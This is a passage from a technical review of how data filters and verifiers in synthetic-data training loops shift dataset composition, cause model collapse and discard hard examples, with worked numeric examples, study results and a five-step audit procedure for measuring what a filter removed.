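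An outside verifier can prevent some of this damage. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies linear regression, where a model estimates the coefficients that relate inputs to an output. The verifier uses a separate estimate of the coefficients, which may be wrong, and accepts a generated data point if it fits that estimate closely enough. In a single round, filtering reduces the random error caused by having little real data but can add systematic error, and the model improves if filtering removes more error than it adds.

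Over many rounds, the model converges to the verifier's estimate. Suppose the true value of a coefficient is 10, the model starts at 14, the verifier's estimate is 9, and each round halves the model's distance from the verifier:

| Round | Model's estimate | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 4 |
| 1 | 11.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 10.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 9.63 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 9.31 | 0.69 |
| Many | 9 | 1 |

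The model improves for two rounds and then gets worse, but stays better than it was at the start. A stricter verifier makes the model converge faster but does not change the value it converges to. With a perfect verifier, the model would converge to the truth.

The proof requires the number of accepted examples to keep growing and to be the same for each independent direction in the input data, so the filter can't remove one kind of input more than another. The theorem therefore explains how a model adopts a verifier's errors, but not how it loses hard examples.

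Yi and colleagues also controlled the mix in an experiment with handwritten digits. They trained an image generator on only 500 real images, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own filtered outputs. The filter kept the most realistic 10% of images of each digit so that the easiest digits wouldn't dominate. They measured how far the generated images were from real ones using Fréchet Inception Distance. The best model scored 21.17, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Retraining without a verifier made the images much worse.

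That is a large gain from 500 images, but the strongest verifier was trained on the full 60,000. With weaker verifiers, progress stopped early or reversed. Even the strongest verifier rejected a disproportionate share of the forms that were hard to generate, and balancing the ten digits did not protect unusual ways of writing each one. Yi and colleagues give this disproportionate rejection as one reason the improvement leveled off.

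In one experiment, a small language model trained for 15 rounds on its own news summaries improved at first and then plateaued. The filter kept the 12.5% of summaries that shared the most words with human-written ones. The test score also measured shared words, so it could not show whether the summaries had become less varied.

### Filters with partial reference data

Some filters score generated examples by their similarity to a sample of real data. If that sample lacks a kind of example, the filter may treat valid instances of it as errors. For example, a bank might compare generated customer questions with real ones from a single city branch. Questions about farm loans would look unusual, and each round of filtering would leave fewer of them for the next model to learn from.

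*When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this problem for normally distributed data, using a filter that keeps the generated examples closest to a fixed target. Earlier work had shown that developers can keep the variance from collapsing if they keep the original data and every later batch in the training set. With the filter, the variance shrinks toward zero even when they do this. After $t$ rounds, it is roughly proportional to $t^{-\psi}$, where a larger $\psi$ means a faster decline. If $\psi$ is 0.5, the variance halves each time the number of rounds quadruples.

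Simulations with less regular distributions gave similar results. After 200 rounds, training sets that accumulated unfiltered data kept between 95% and 104% of their original spread. With filtering, they kept between 1% and 14%, and generating more examples per round did not reliably help. In one simulation with a minority group, that group made up 21% of the data without filtering and 17% with it, but the filtered data kept only 14% of its original spread, so a developer who checked only group sizes would have missed most of the loss.

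Qiao and colleagues then trained image generators for ten rounds on CIFAR-10, STL-10 (a more varied set of objects) and CelebA (faces). Ten parties each held a skewed part of the real data to use as a reference. The filters kept a quarter of the generated images, and a control kept the same number at random. In the table, distance means Fréchet Inception Distance (lower is better), and recall, which measures diversity, is the share of real images that fall within the range of the generated ones.

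| Selection method | CIFAR-10 distance | CIFAR-10 recall | STL-10 distance | STL-10 recall | CelebA distance | CelebA recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 106 | 0.48 | 95 | 0.53 | 96 | 0.28 |
| Closest to cluster centers | 102 | 0.40 | 89 | 0.53 | 87 | 0.48 |
| Closest to the average real image | 116 | 0.35 | 111 | 0.58 | 87 | 0.46 |
| Matching the variation in real images | 115 | 0.47 | 131 | 0.55 | 92 | 0.51 |
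| Combined reference from all parties | 71 | 0.58 | 65 | 0.71 | 69 | 0.71 |

On CIFAR-10, all three ordinary filters had lower recall than random selection. On STL-10, their recall matched or slightly exceeded that of random selection, and on CelebA it was much higher. So a partial reference doesn't always reduce diversity. Qiao and colleagues suggest that faces, like those in CelebA, are so alike in structure that even a skewed sample helps a filter recognize a good face.

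The coverage of the reference data still seems to matter a great deal. The combined reference, which the parties built without sharing raw images, gave the best distance and recall on all three datasets. When each party instead held a representative sample of CIFAR-10, the ordinary filters slowed the collapse. With airplanes as the only reference, the share of other classes fell rapidly.

### Errors that never come back for correction

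The examples a filter wrongly accepts can also accumulate. Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly. Another 20% of its answers contain errors that the verifier usually catches, and the last 10% contain errors that look convincing. The verifier accepts 95% of correct answers, 10% of answers with obvious errors and 95% of those with convincing ones. If each new model reproduces the mix of accepted answers, the first three rounds go as follows:

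| Round | Verifier's acceptance rate | Obvious errors after filtering | Convincing errors after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 2.6% | 12.2% |
| 2 | 93% | 0.3% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 95% | Almost none | 12.5% |

The total error rate falls from 30% to 12.5%, but the convincing errors become slightly more common, and the verifier can't distinguish the remaining errors from correct answers. Wrong majority answers that pass an agreement filter could persist in the same way.

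*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) studies a related loop in which a cheap "student" model answers questions and a verifier checks the answers. A stronger model rewrites the rejected answers, and the student trains on those corrections. Errors that the verifier accepts never enter the training data. If the student initially gets a share $q_0$ of questions wrong and the verifier accepts a share $\beta_0$ of those wrong answers, the eventual error rate in the paper's theory is at most about $q_0\beta_0$. For example, if 30% of answers are wrong and the verifier accepts 40% of those, the limit is about 12%. The error rate could be lower if the corrections also taught the student to avoid errors that the verifier missed.

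They measured $\beta_0$ on math problems whose known answers were hidden from the verifier. When GPT-4o-mini checked grade-school problems, it accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a 0.5-billion-parameter student and 55% of those from a 14-billion-parameter student. The larger student made fewer mistakes, but they were harder to catch. A filter that worked well in the first round may therefore miss a larger share of errors as the student improves.

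Stronger verifiers accepted fewer wrong answers. On harder problems, GPT-4o-mini accepted 42% of one student's wrong answers, while two stronger models accepted only 5% to 9%. But one of the stronger models, GPT-4.1, rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong, so it must have rejected some correct ones.

The training loop failed. Training on corrections made the students worse with every teacher the researchers tried, and some students eventually got every answer wrong. The corrections came only from rejected answers, so they overrepresented hard problems and unfamiliar styles, which broke the students' answer format. The experiment therefore never tested the predicted limit of $q_0\beta_0$, and each training run used only one random seed. It does clearly show that a verifier's acceptance rate can't reveal the errors the verifier misses. During one run, the error rate measured with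 the verifier was about 3% for the answers that users would receive, while the true rate varied between 14% and 32%.

### When repetition changes little

Training repeatedly on generated data doesn't always amplify a model's tendencies. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave models traits such as flattery or superstitious optimism, then trained each new model on the previous one's outputs. "Idempotent" means that repeating an operation has no further effect. The researchers counted a trait as amplified if its score rose by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in the fourth round or later.

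Only 12 of the 270 runs that used generated documents amplified the trait. Amplification was also rare and fragile when the models trained on chat responses. In one case, starting with 24 examples of superstitious optimism led to amplification, but starting with 26 made the trait almost disappear by the sixth round. With larger datasets, traits usually stayed at about the same level, and in one test they did so for 20 rounds.

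This is good evidence that repetition alone usually doesn't exaggerate a trait. It is weaker evidence about filtering, because these runs had no quality filter. The odds formula also predicts no change when every kind of example has the same acceptance rate. Each round restarted from the initial model, which limited how far changes could build up.

The DPO tests are closer to filtering because they consistently favored one kind of response. The preferred response came from the latest model and the rejected one from the initial model. Traits reliably grew stronger when each round continued from the previous model, but mostly did not when training restarted. Restarting may therefore be an easy way to limit the effect of a biased filter, although Roe and colleagues didn't test this.

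The study tests whether traits become stronger, but a developer worried about selection bias also needs to know whether uncommon behavior survives. Some traits faded, which is reassuring for flattery but would be a loss for a trait like careful hedging.

### What fresh human data can do

Adding new human data in each round replaces some of the hard examples that filtering removes. Suppose a fixed share of every training set is new human data, in which 20% of examples are hard, and the filter still accepts generated hard examples half as often as easy ones. The share of hard examples in the training set eventually settles at 3.7% if 10% of the data is new, and at 13.7% if half is new. Both are below the 20% in the human data because the filter still favors easy examples.

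Ferbach and colleagues repeated their classifier-confidence experiment with real images as two-thirds of the training data. The class proportions stayed roughly even, and the average reward still rose before leveling off. Their theory guarantees that the model stays close to the real data only if the real share is greater than $(K-1)/K$, where $K$ is the number of outputs users choose from. This threshold is one-half for two outputs and three-quarters for four. A smaller share might also work, but the proof doesn't cover it.

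Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, reach a more optimistic conclusion for a simple language model without a quality filter. If the training set stays the same size, the model's squared error settles at about five times its initial level when 10% of the data is fresh, and at 1.3 times when 50% is fresh. If the training set keeps growing and the fresh share never falls below a fixed minimum, the error eventually disappears. This result depends on the fresh examples being new and representative.

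Experiments with small amounts of real data are less encouraging. Briesch and colleagues found that adding 10% fresh data each round slowed the loss of diversity over 50 generations but didn't stop it. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), a limited amount of real data was not enough to counteract selection intended to mislead the model. Accidental bias may be easier to offset.

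Fresh data may also become harder to find as models train on each other's outputs. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) shows that two such models settle into a stable state if both use enough real data. But selecting more of one model's data to suit its users can eventually make that model suit them less, because the selected data changes the other model, whose outputs the first model then trains on. The proof relies on simplifying assumptions that neural networks don't generally satisfy, although the researchers report similar behavior in experiments.

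Developers should also avoid applying the same biased filter to fresh human data. In the example where half of the training set is fresh, filtering the human data would reduce its share of hard examples from 20% to 11%. The share of hard examples in the whole training set would then settle at 7.5% instead of 13.7%.

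## Whether the discarded examples were worth keeping

A filter that removes hard problems changes the dataset, but it harms the trained model only if training on those problems would have improved it. The obvious test is to train one model on the filtered data and another on the unfiltered data. These comparisons usually show small differences, and many don't separate the effect of filtering from the effect of having less data.

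The fairest comparison is between the kept examples and a random sample of the same size, but a developer who has already generated a pool of examples also wants to know whether training on the kept examples works better than training on the whole pool.

### When filtering makes little difference

Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, held dataset size fixed. Their study belongs to OpenThoughts, a project that builds public datasets for training reasoning models. The team generated 63,200 answers to math questions, applied one filter at a time, and drew 31,600 of the surviving answers at random. They fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter model on each set and averaged its scores on eight tests of math, coding and science:

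| Answers used for training | Number | Average score | Math score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63,200 | 41.9 | 65.6 |
| Random half | 31,600 | 41.6 | 64.8 |
| Shortest | 31,600 | 41.1 | 63.7 |
| English only | 31,600 | 41.1 | 63.1 |
| Verified by a GPT model | 31,600 | 40.0 | 61.4 |
| No long paragraphs | 31,600 | 38.0 | 64.5 |

No filter beat keeping a random half of the answers. Training on the verified answers gave a score 1.6 points lower, about two and a half standard errors. Doubling the number of answers added only 0.3 points, so dataset size hardly mattered here. Some filters did better on coding and science data, but none clearly beat using every answer. Guha and colleagues left answer filtering out of their final pipeline.

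The same team found that removing easy questions helped in this pipeline, although removing wrong answers did not. They tried keeping the questions that GPT-4o-mini rated hardest, or those to which a model wrote the longest responses. The best of these filters beat random selection by about 4% in math and 6% in coding.

In *NaturalReasoning*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2025) report a tiny gain from filtering answers. They had a language model compare each generated answer with a reference, and kept 7,646 of 12,349 examples. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, their model scored 32.15% after training on the filtered set and 31.82% after training on the full one. On MMLU-Pro, a broader test of knowledge, the scores were 50.06% and 49.92%.

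GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, and Yuan and colleagues normally average three saved versions of each model, so the first gain amounts to two more correct answers out of 594. The model had scored 31.82% and 49.79% before any of this training. It learned little from either dataset that these tests could detect, so the experiment provides little evidence about filtering.

In *Terminal-Universe*, filtering added 0.4 points on simpler tasks and 2.2 on harder ones. These comparisons probably understate the benefit, because the filtered sets were smaller than the unfiltered ones. In another test in the same paper, doubling the number of simpler tasks from about 17,600 to 35,100 raised the score from 53.2 to 56.0. If each doubling adds the same amount, a random sample of 25,400 records would score about 54.7, compared with 56.4 for the filtered set of that size. The filter's advantage on simpler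 tasks at equal size would then be about 1.7 points instead of 0.4, though that is still within the spread between runs.

Filtering helped more when the training tasks were harder, though one might expect it to do the most damage there. A likely reason is that attempts at harder tasks had failed more often, so the filter had more faulty records to remove. The researchers scored every model on the same benchmark, so the result doesn't show whether filtering helped or hurt on the hardest test tasks.

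A filter can help when it selects for something other than correctness. *FrontierSmith* (2026) describes a method that generates open-ended coding problems, which have no single best solution, and keeps those for which a model's sampled solutions use different ideas. A model trained on 200 filtered problems scored 10.62 on the FrontierCS benchmark, compared with 8.57 for one trained on 200 unfiltered problems. On ALE-bench, the filtered set led to a score of 633.6, compared with 564.4 for the unfiltered set.

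### Wrong answers to hard problems

Training on the discarded examples is a more direct way to find out whether they were worth keeping. Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *OpenCodeReasoning*, did this with solutions to programming problems that DeepSeek-R1 had written. They ran unit tests on the solutions, then fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on three sets:

| Training data | Solutions | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests |
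|---|---|---|---|
| All solutions | 445,618 | 54.1 | 16.59 |
| Solutions that passed | 151,251 | 47.0 | 15.34 |
| Solutions that failed | 151,251 | 52.3 | 15.53 |

Training on failed solutions produced higher scores than training on the same number of correct ones, by 5.3 points on LiveCodeBench and a negligible amount on CodeContests. Ahmad and colleagues found that the failed solutions came from harder questions, so the comparison changed difficulty and correctness together and doesn't show that errors are useful. Failed attempts at hard problems were apparently better training data than correct solutions to easy ones. Separating the two effects would require correct and incorrect solutions to the same questions.

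Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, came closer to that. They generated 16 responses to each of 3,000 math questions, of which 22,222 were correct and 25,778 incorrect. Across several models, training on the incorrect responses gave 97.7% of the accuracy that training on the correct ones did, and 94.7% of the improvement over the untrained model. The two sets were not exactly matched, since the incorrect set was 16% larger and must still have leaned toward the harder questions. But differences of that size are unlikely to hide a large loss of accuracy from training on wrong answers.

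Yu and colleagues tested the models on the questions from the training data and found that they had not simply memorized the mistakes. A 4-billion-parameter model had originally answered about 13% of these questions correctly. It got 34.6% right after training on wrong answers to them, and 36.4% after training on correct ones. The researchers conclude that this kind of training mainly teaches a model to reason in long, organized steps, using knowledge it already has. If so, wrong answers should be less useful to a model that already reasons well and needs to learn new facts or fix a particular misconception.

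Incorrect responses helped most when correct ones were scarce. Training on 512 correct responses gave an average accuracy of 20.4% on five math tests. Adding five incorrect responses for every correct one raised it to 26.4%. This also made the dataset six times as large, so the gain doesn't show that incorrect responses help more than additional correct ones would have. For hard problems, however, getting more correct responses may be impractical.

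Yu and colleagues also tested whether losing whole problems matters. They compared training on 128 responses to each of 500 questions with training on 4 responses to each of 16,000, keeping only the correct responses. The resulting models performed almost equally well. For agents, however, *Terminal-Universe* reports that doubling the number of tasks by adding new environments raised the score by 2.8 points, while adding a second solution to each existing task raised it by 0.7. Neither result shows what effect a biased filter has. The 500 questions were a random sample of the larger set, so they had much the same mix of difficulty, whereas a filter removes a particular kind of question.

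Other experiments also suggest that responses with wrong final answers can be useful for training, but they change several things at once. Fan and colleagues got better results from 1,000 unfiltered traces than from 421 correct ones, without matching the sizes. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that generated reasoning with wrong final answers can be better training data than correct solutions written by people. The paper attributes this to the generated text being closer to what the model would write itself. If so, the advantage comes partly from the text's familiarity to the model.

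A response can also reach the correct answer through poor reasoning. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) compares a medical model before and after training on another model's reasoning. On 784 questions that both versions answered correctly, 22.1% of the original model's steps were wrong, compared with 37.5% of the trained model's (excluding steps the audit could not classify). A filter that checks only the final answer would keep all of these responses. It can also discard sound reasoning that ends in a slip.

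### Do difficult preference pairs hurt?

The results so far suggest that hard problems are worth keeping, sometimes even with wrong answers. For preference pairs, some of the best-known evidence suggests the opposite. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that overly difficult pairs make a model worse because they exceed what a model of its size can learn.

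They measure difficulty by how badly a model predicts the label of a pair it has not seen. The team splits the dataset in half, trains a model on one half with DPO, and tests it on the other half. Repeating this three times in both directions gives every pair three scores. Let $y_w$ be the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one, and let $\pi$ and $\pi_0$ be the probabilities that the model assigns to a response after and before DPO. The implicit reward gap is

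$$g=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}$$

where $\beta$ is a constant. It measures how much more DPO has favored the preferred response than the rejected one. The difficulty score is the loss $-\log\sigma(g)$. If $g$ is 3, the loss is 0.05 and the pair counts as easy. If $g$ is zero, the loss is 0.69. If $g$ is −3, the model firmly favors the rejected response, the loss is 3.05, and the pair counts as very difficult.

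Training on only the easier pairs worked better for all four models and both datasets that Gao and colleagues tried. On UltraFeedback, keeping the easiest half raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 18.2% to 24.9% for Llama 3 8B and from 15.1% to 27.1% for Mistral 7B. Dataset size can't explain the gain, because the selected set was smaller than the original. Longer responses may explain part of the gain, since the unadjusted win rates rose even more and the researchers acknowledge that their method favors length.

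The best cutoff depended on the model's size. In tests with three Qwen2.5 models, the estimated best share of the data to keep was 64% for the 3-billion-parameter model and 81% for the 14-billion-parameter one. If this pattern holds more widely, a filter tuned for a small model will discard pairs that a larger one could use. The result also supports calling at least some of these pairs "difficult", because a larger model should gain little from pairs that are wrong.

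The difficulty score can't distinguish a hard pair from a mislabeled or unusual one, because it measures disagreement with models trained on the rest of the dataset, much like an agreement filter. Suppose the preferred response in most pairs is a confident guess, but in one pair it is, correctly, a question about what the user meant. People may find that choice obvious, but the models would score the guess higher, so the pair would get a high loss.

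Gao and colleagues tested for label errors by reversing the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs. This did not help, which they take as evidence that label errors are not the main problem. The test is weak, because reversing every label helps only if more than half of them were wrong. In a better test, they used a reward model to decide which labels to reverse. This raised Llama 3's length-controlled win rate only from 18.2% to 19.1%, though that result depends on how well the reward model recognizes errors.

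### Removing label errors from the comparison

Label errors are probably more common among difficult pairs. Under the model of preferences that most reward models use, about 5% of labels favor the worse response when the gap in quality is 3, and about 45% do when it is 0.2. A filter that drops pairs with small gaps would therefore lower the error rate of the remaining labels, even if difficulty itself did no harm.

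In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?* (ICLR 2026), Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues tried to remove this complication. They assumed access to an oracle, a reward model that gives the true score of any response, and called a pair of responses easy if their scores were far apart. They then varied the difficulty of the training data for reward models, DPO and GRPO (a form of reinforcement learning).

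Easier pairs consistently worked better, especially for small models. Training on only the easiest 20% often matched or beat training on everything. The advantage persisted when the researchers added noise to the reward estimates, which is stronger evidence than the reversed labels that mislabeling isn't the only reason small-gap pairs are less useful.

Even so, it doesn't show that a developer can safely drop ambiguous pairs. An oracle gives every response a single score, which can't represent reasonable disagreement. The gap may also be a proxy for the quality of the preferred response. A pair with a large gap often contains one very good response, and DPO could benefit from that response whether or not the comparison is easy.

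Wibisono and colleagues note that earlier studies disagreed about whether large or small gaps are better. Some of this disagreement arises because the studies measured the gap differently. The explicit gap is the difference between the scores that a separate reward model gives two responses, while the implicit gap $g$ comes from the trained model's own probabilities. Huang, Wu and colleagues report in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for LLM Alignment?* that the two often give contradictory ratings of the same data. A pair with a large explicit gap and a small implicit one might be particularly useful, because one response is clearly better and the model hasn't learned that yet.

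The implicit gap also explains how one selection rule can seem to favor both hard and moderate examples. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, used this gap to select 10% of the pairs in each of four datasets. A developer who looks for pairs with $g$ near zero avoids both the pairs that the model already gets right and those with a large negative $g$, which have the highest losses. That developer would therefore discard the most difficult pairs, as Gao and colleagues do, but would also discard the easiest, which they keep.

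### Why reinforcement learning can use harder prompts

In reinforcement learning, difficulty usually belongs to the prompt instead of the pair. The usual form of GRPO explains why hard prompts can be valuable. It samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. If correct responses earn 1, incorrect ones earn 0, and a share $p$ of the group is correct, each correct response gets a weight of

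$$\frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

A success has a weight of 0.33 at a pass rate of 0.9 and 3 at a pass rate of 0.1, so a rare success on a hard prompt counts nine times as much as a routine success on an easy one. The model also learns from its own checked responses, so it doesn't have to imitate text that is far beyond its ability. A preference pair with two nearly equal responses has neither advantage.

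The model learns nothing from a group of responses that all fail, so the best difficulty for reinforcement learning depends on both the model and how many responses the developer can generate for each problem.

### More data favors harder examples

When fine-tuning on worked solutions, dataset size can determine whether the discarded examples were worth keeping. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning*, removed either the longest or the shortest 10% of solutions from math training sets of different sizes. Removing the longest helped when the set was small and hurt when it was large. Removing the shortest made little difference for small sets and helped for large ones.

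This comparison largely avoids the problem of unequal size, because both filters removed the same number of examples. It uses the length of the reference solution as a measure of difficulty, which is imperfect because some solutions are long only because their author was wordy. But Liu and colleagues checked that a strong model was less likely to solve problems with longer solutions.

They then trained two math models on seven separate ranges of difficulty, using 1,000 to 128,000 examples from each. For a fixed number of examples, medium difficulty worked best, and the best difficulty rose as the number of examples grew. The stronger model benefited from a wider range. Each model saw its examples once, in batches of 64, so the smallest datasets gave about 16 updates and the largest gave 2,000. Longer training may therefore explain some of the apparent effect of dataset size, although the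 researchers report that the training loss had leveled off in all their experiments.

Their explanation uses a bound from learning theory. Leaving out smaller terms, it is approximately

$$\text{test loss}\;\lesssim\;\text{training loss}+C\sqrt{\frac{K}{2n}}+C\,T$$

where $n$ is the number of examples, $K$ measures how far training moves the model from its starting point, $T$ measures how much the training and test problems differ, and $C$ is the largest possible loss. Hard examples may require a bigger change to the model, which raises $K$. Easy examples may resemble the hard test problems less, which raises $T$. Only the term with $K$ shrinks as $n$ grows.

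Suppose the term with $K$ is 0.30 for a hard dataset and 0.10 for an easy one, and the term with $T$ is 0.05 for the hard dataset and 0.15 for the easy one. The totals are 0.35 for the hard data and 0.25 for the easy data, so the easy data is better. With sixteen times as many examples, the term with $K$ falls to a quarter of its size. The totals become 0.125 and 0.175, so the hard data is better. The bound does not prove that harder data always raises $K$, and Liu and colleagues describe that step as an interpretation.

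This could reconcile some of the opposing results. OpenCodeReasoning trained on more than 150,000 solutions, where hard problems should be most useful. But size can't explain everything, since Guha and colleagues gained from harder questions with only 31,600 examples. The works also mean different things by "difficult":

| Work | What counts as difficult | What worked better |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Models trained on similar pairs reject the label | Dropping the most difficult |
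| Wibisono and colleagues | Two responses have similar true scores | Keeping the easiest |
| Guha and colleagues | A model rates the question as hard or answers it at length | Keeping the most difficult |
| Liu and colleagues | The reference solution is long | Easier for small sets, harder for large ones |

A prompt can be difficult by one of these measures and easy by another. A long proof is hard to write, but a pair that contrasts a valid proof with an obviously broken one is easy to judge. A developer could therefore keep hard prompts while dropping hard pairs, by pairing responses of clearly different quality to difficult questions.

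### What an average score can hide

Most of these comparisons use an average score, which can improve while performance on a small group of prompts gets worse. Suppose 5% of a benchmark's prompts are edge cases. If a filter raises accuracy by 1 point on ordinary prompts and lowers it by 15 points on edge cases, the average still rises by 0.2 points. A benchmark with no edge cases would show a gain of 1 point.

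Liu and colleagues found this kind of split when they separated test results by difficulty. They used generated arithmetic problems, in which the number of operations sets the difficulty precisely, and trained models on 5,000 or 10,000 problems of a single level. Training on easy problems improved performance on easy test problems but worsened it on hard ones. Training on very hard problems with too little data lowered performance at every level. Each level had only 50 test problems, so individual scores are noisy, but the pattern extends across levels from 2 to 20 operations.

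The arithmetic problems have exact answers, so the experiment shows what can happen to hard examples, not ambiguous ones. For borderline requests, the benchmarks used to compare preference data are even less informative. The filter in *R.I.P*, for example, raised the AlpacaEval score while removing every prompt that the test models had refused on safety grounds. Gao and colleagues also report gains on AlpacaEval, but those gains don't show whether the discarded edge-case pairs were useless or taught distinctions that the benchmark doesn't test.

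## How to measure what a filter removed

A developer can find out what a filter removed by comparing the rejected examples with the kept ones, which is faster than training a model and checking its benchmark scores. The checks that developers usually publish are meant to show that the filter's verdicts are reliable, but a filter can pass them and still remove most of one kind of example.

### What the usual checks miss

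One common check is to have a second judge evaluate a sample of the same data. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes a dataset for training an AI agent to delegate parts of a task to other agents and give each one access only to the tools and files it needs. The researchers generated 4,413 trajectories and kept the 2,871 (65%) that met all of a judge's criteria. To test the judge, they had a second model, GPT-6 Sol, evaluate 100 random trajectories from the unfiltered set. The two judges agreed on 91% of them.

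This is good evidence of consistency, since two judges that each accepted 65% of trajectories at random would agree only about 55% of the time. Still, there may be sound but unusual trajectories that both judges reject. The share of the filter's rejections that GPT-6 Sol disagreed with also depends on the direction of the disagreements. The filter rejected about 35 of every 100 trajectories, so GPT-6 Sol disagreed with about a quarter of the rejections if it would have accepted all nine disputed trajectories, and with none if it would have rejected all nine.

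The same paper lists the subjects of the kept trajectories and concludes that filtering did not concentrate the data in one area. The three largest subjects are software engineering, data analytics, and security and compliance. But a list of the kept subjects can't show how filtering changed the mix. Security and compliance, for example, could have fallen from 40% of the generated trajectories to 25% of the kept ones and still be among the three largest.

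The other common check is for people to inspect a sample of the kept examples. This estimates precision, the share of accepted examples that are correct. Rejecting correct examples lowers only recall, the share of correct examples that the filter accepts. The rule-based checker in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, for example, had perfect precision despite its 52 false rejections.

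*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset for testing whether a product description supports a claim about the product, such as that a laptop stand is silver. Each generated example came with a label, and 21 judges (seven models with three prompts each) voted on it. The majority vote matched the original label for 11,310 of the 12,726 examples. An expert checked 400 of these matching labels and overturned 12 (3.0%).

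That sample deliberately overrepresented split votes, which made up 75% of it but only 59.2% of all agreed examples. All 12 errors were among the 300 examples with split votes, an error rate of 4.0%, so the estimated error rate for all agreed examples is 0.592 × 4.0%, or 2.37%. The actual rate could be somewhat higher, because finding no errors in 100 unanimous examples doesn't rule out an error rate of up to about 3% among them.

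The audit found that the agreed labels were mostly right, but it did not cover the other 1,416 examples. Scarinci and colleagues sent those to an expert instead of dropping them, so we can estimate how many correct labels an agreement filter would have removed. The original label was wrong in 946 cases and therefore right in about 470. A filter that dropped all 1,416 would have discarded those 470 correctly labeled examples, and the audit of agreed examples would still have found an error rate of 3.0%. Adding similar judges would not help much because the judges' errors were correlated. The researchers estimate that the 21 votes were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones.

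### An audit in five steps

To measure selection bias, a developer needs to examine both sides of the filter:

1. Save the rejected examples, with the score, the stage that rejected them and the version of the filter.
2. Label the kept and rejected examples by difficulty, length, topic and the rule at issue.
3. Calculate the acceptance rate for each group.
4. Use a permutation test to check whether the differences between groups could be due to chance.
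5. Have someone independently check a sample of rejections from every group.

The log should record the stage at which each example was lost, because losses can occur throughout a pipeline. During development, Greenstein and colleagues typically saw 20% to 50% of their function-calling examples fail at a given stage, depending on the stage and the type of function. The log should also separate rejections from crashes. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested four mathematical checkers on correct answers, and one returned no verdict on 12.7% of its inputs. It accepted every correct answer it processed, so loosening its standards would not have recovered any of the lost answers.

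The labels in the second step should not come from the filter. Suppose a developer measures difficulty by pass rate, using the same verifier that filters the data, and that verifier can't parse some notation. Easy problems in that notation will have low pass rates, so the audit will show a loss of hard problems when the filter actually removed them because of their notation. Using a separate verifier, or a person who can't see the filter's decisions, avoids this error. Examples on which two rules conflict need labels for both rules, or the audit won't detect a filter that rejects such examples.

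### Acceptance rates by group

An, Kadhe and colleagues (2026), in *STaD*, published enough counts to calculate acceptance rates by difficulty. They were building tests, not training data, but the filter works the same way. A large model broke each problem into steps and wrote versions in which some of the steps were already solved. The filter kept the problem only if the large model then answered every version correctly. The researchers also reported how many problems a smaller model, Granite 3.3 8B, could solve before and after filtering. Subtracting these counts from the totals gives the following rates:

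| Problem set | Kept, if the smaller model solved it | Kept, if it did not | Change in the smaller model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToT Arithmetic (dates and times) | 84% | 76% | +2.3 points |
| GSM8K | 92% | 70% | +2.4 points |
| Math-Hard | 74% | 49% | +9.8 points |

An and colleagues treat the first two changes in accuracy as small and conclude that filtering preserved the diversity of those sets. But on GSM8K the filter removed 30% of the problems that the smaller model couldn't solve, compared with 8% of those it could. Average accuracy hardly changed because only 147 of the 1,319 problems were unsolved to begin with. In the covariance identity, a rare feature has low variance, which limits how much filtering can change its average.

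An and colleagues also sorted the problems into 40 topics and compared each topic's share before and after filtering. For Math-Hard, the correlation was 0.675 with a p-value below 0.001, which they took to confirm that filtering was unbiased. That p-value only rules out that the two sets of shares are unrelated, which was never likely because the kept problems are a subset of the original ones. An audit needs to test whether the shares differ. A correlation of 0.675 leaves more than half of the variation in the kept shares unexplained. They acknowledge elsewhere that the kept Math-Hard problems may be easier.

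A permutation test checks whether a difference between kept and rejected examples could be due to chance if the filter ignored the feature being measured. The developer shuffles the "kept" and "rejected" marks at random, recalculates the difference between the groups, and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a difference at least as large as the real one. For Math-Hard, random shuffling would put an average of 283 solved problems among the 773 kept ones, with a standard deviation of about 9. The actual number was 359. For GSM8K, the average would be 1,045 with a standard deviation of about 4, and the actual number was 1,073. Both actual numbers are too far above the average to be plausibly explained by chance.

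If the dataset has several responses to each prompt, the developer should shuffle the group labels between prompts and keep each prompt's responses together. Otherwise, related responses count as independent evidence, and the result looks more certain than it is. An audit that compares many groups will also find some large differences by chance. To account for this, the developer can record the largest difference in each shuffle and compare the real differences with those.

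The test shows whether a difference is detectable, but not whether it matters. With 100,000 examples, a one-percentage-point gap can be statistically significant but harmless. In a small group, the test can miss a large gap. This limitation also affected the comparison of kept and removed pairs in *PADMÉ*.

### Checking the rejections

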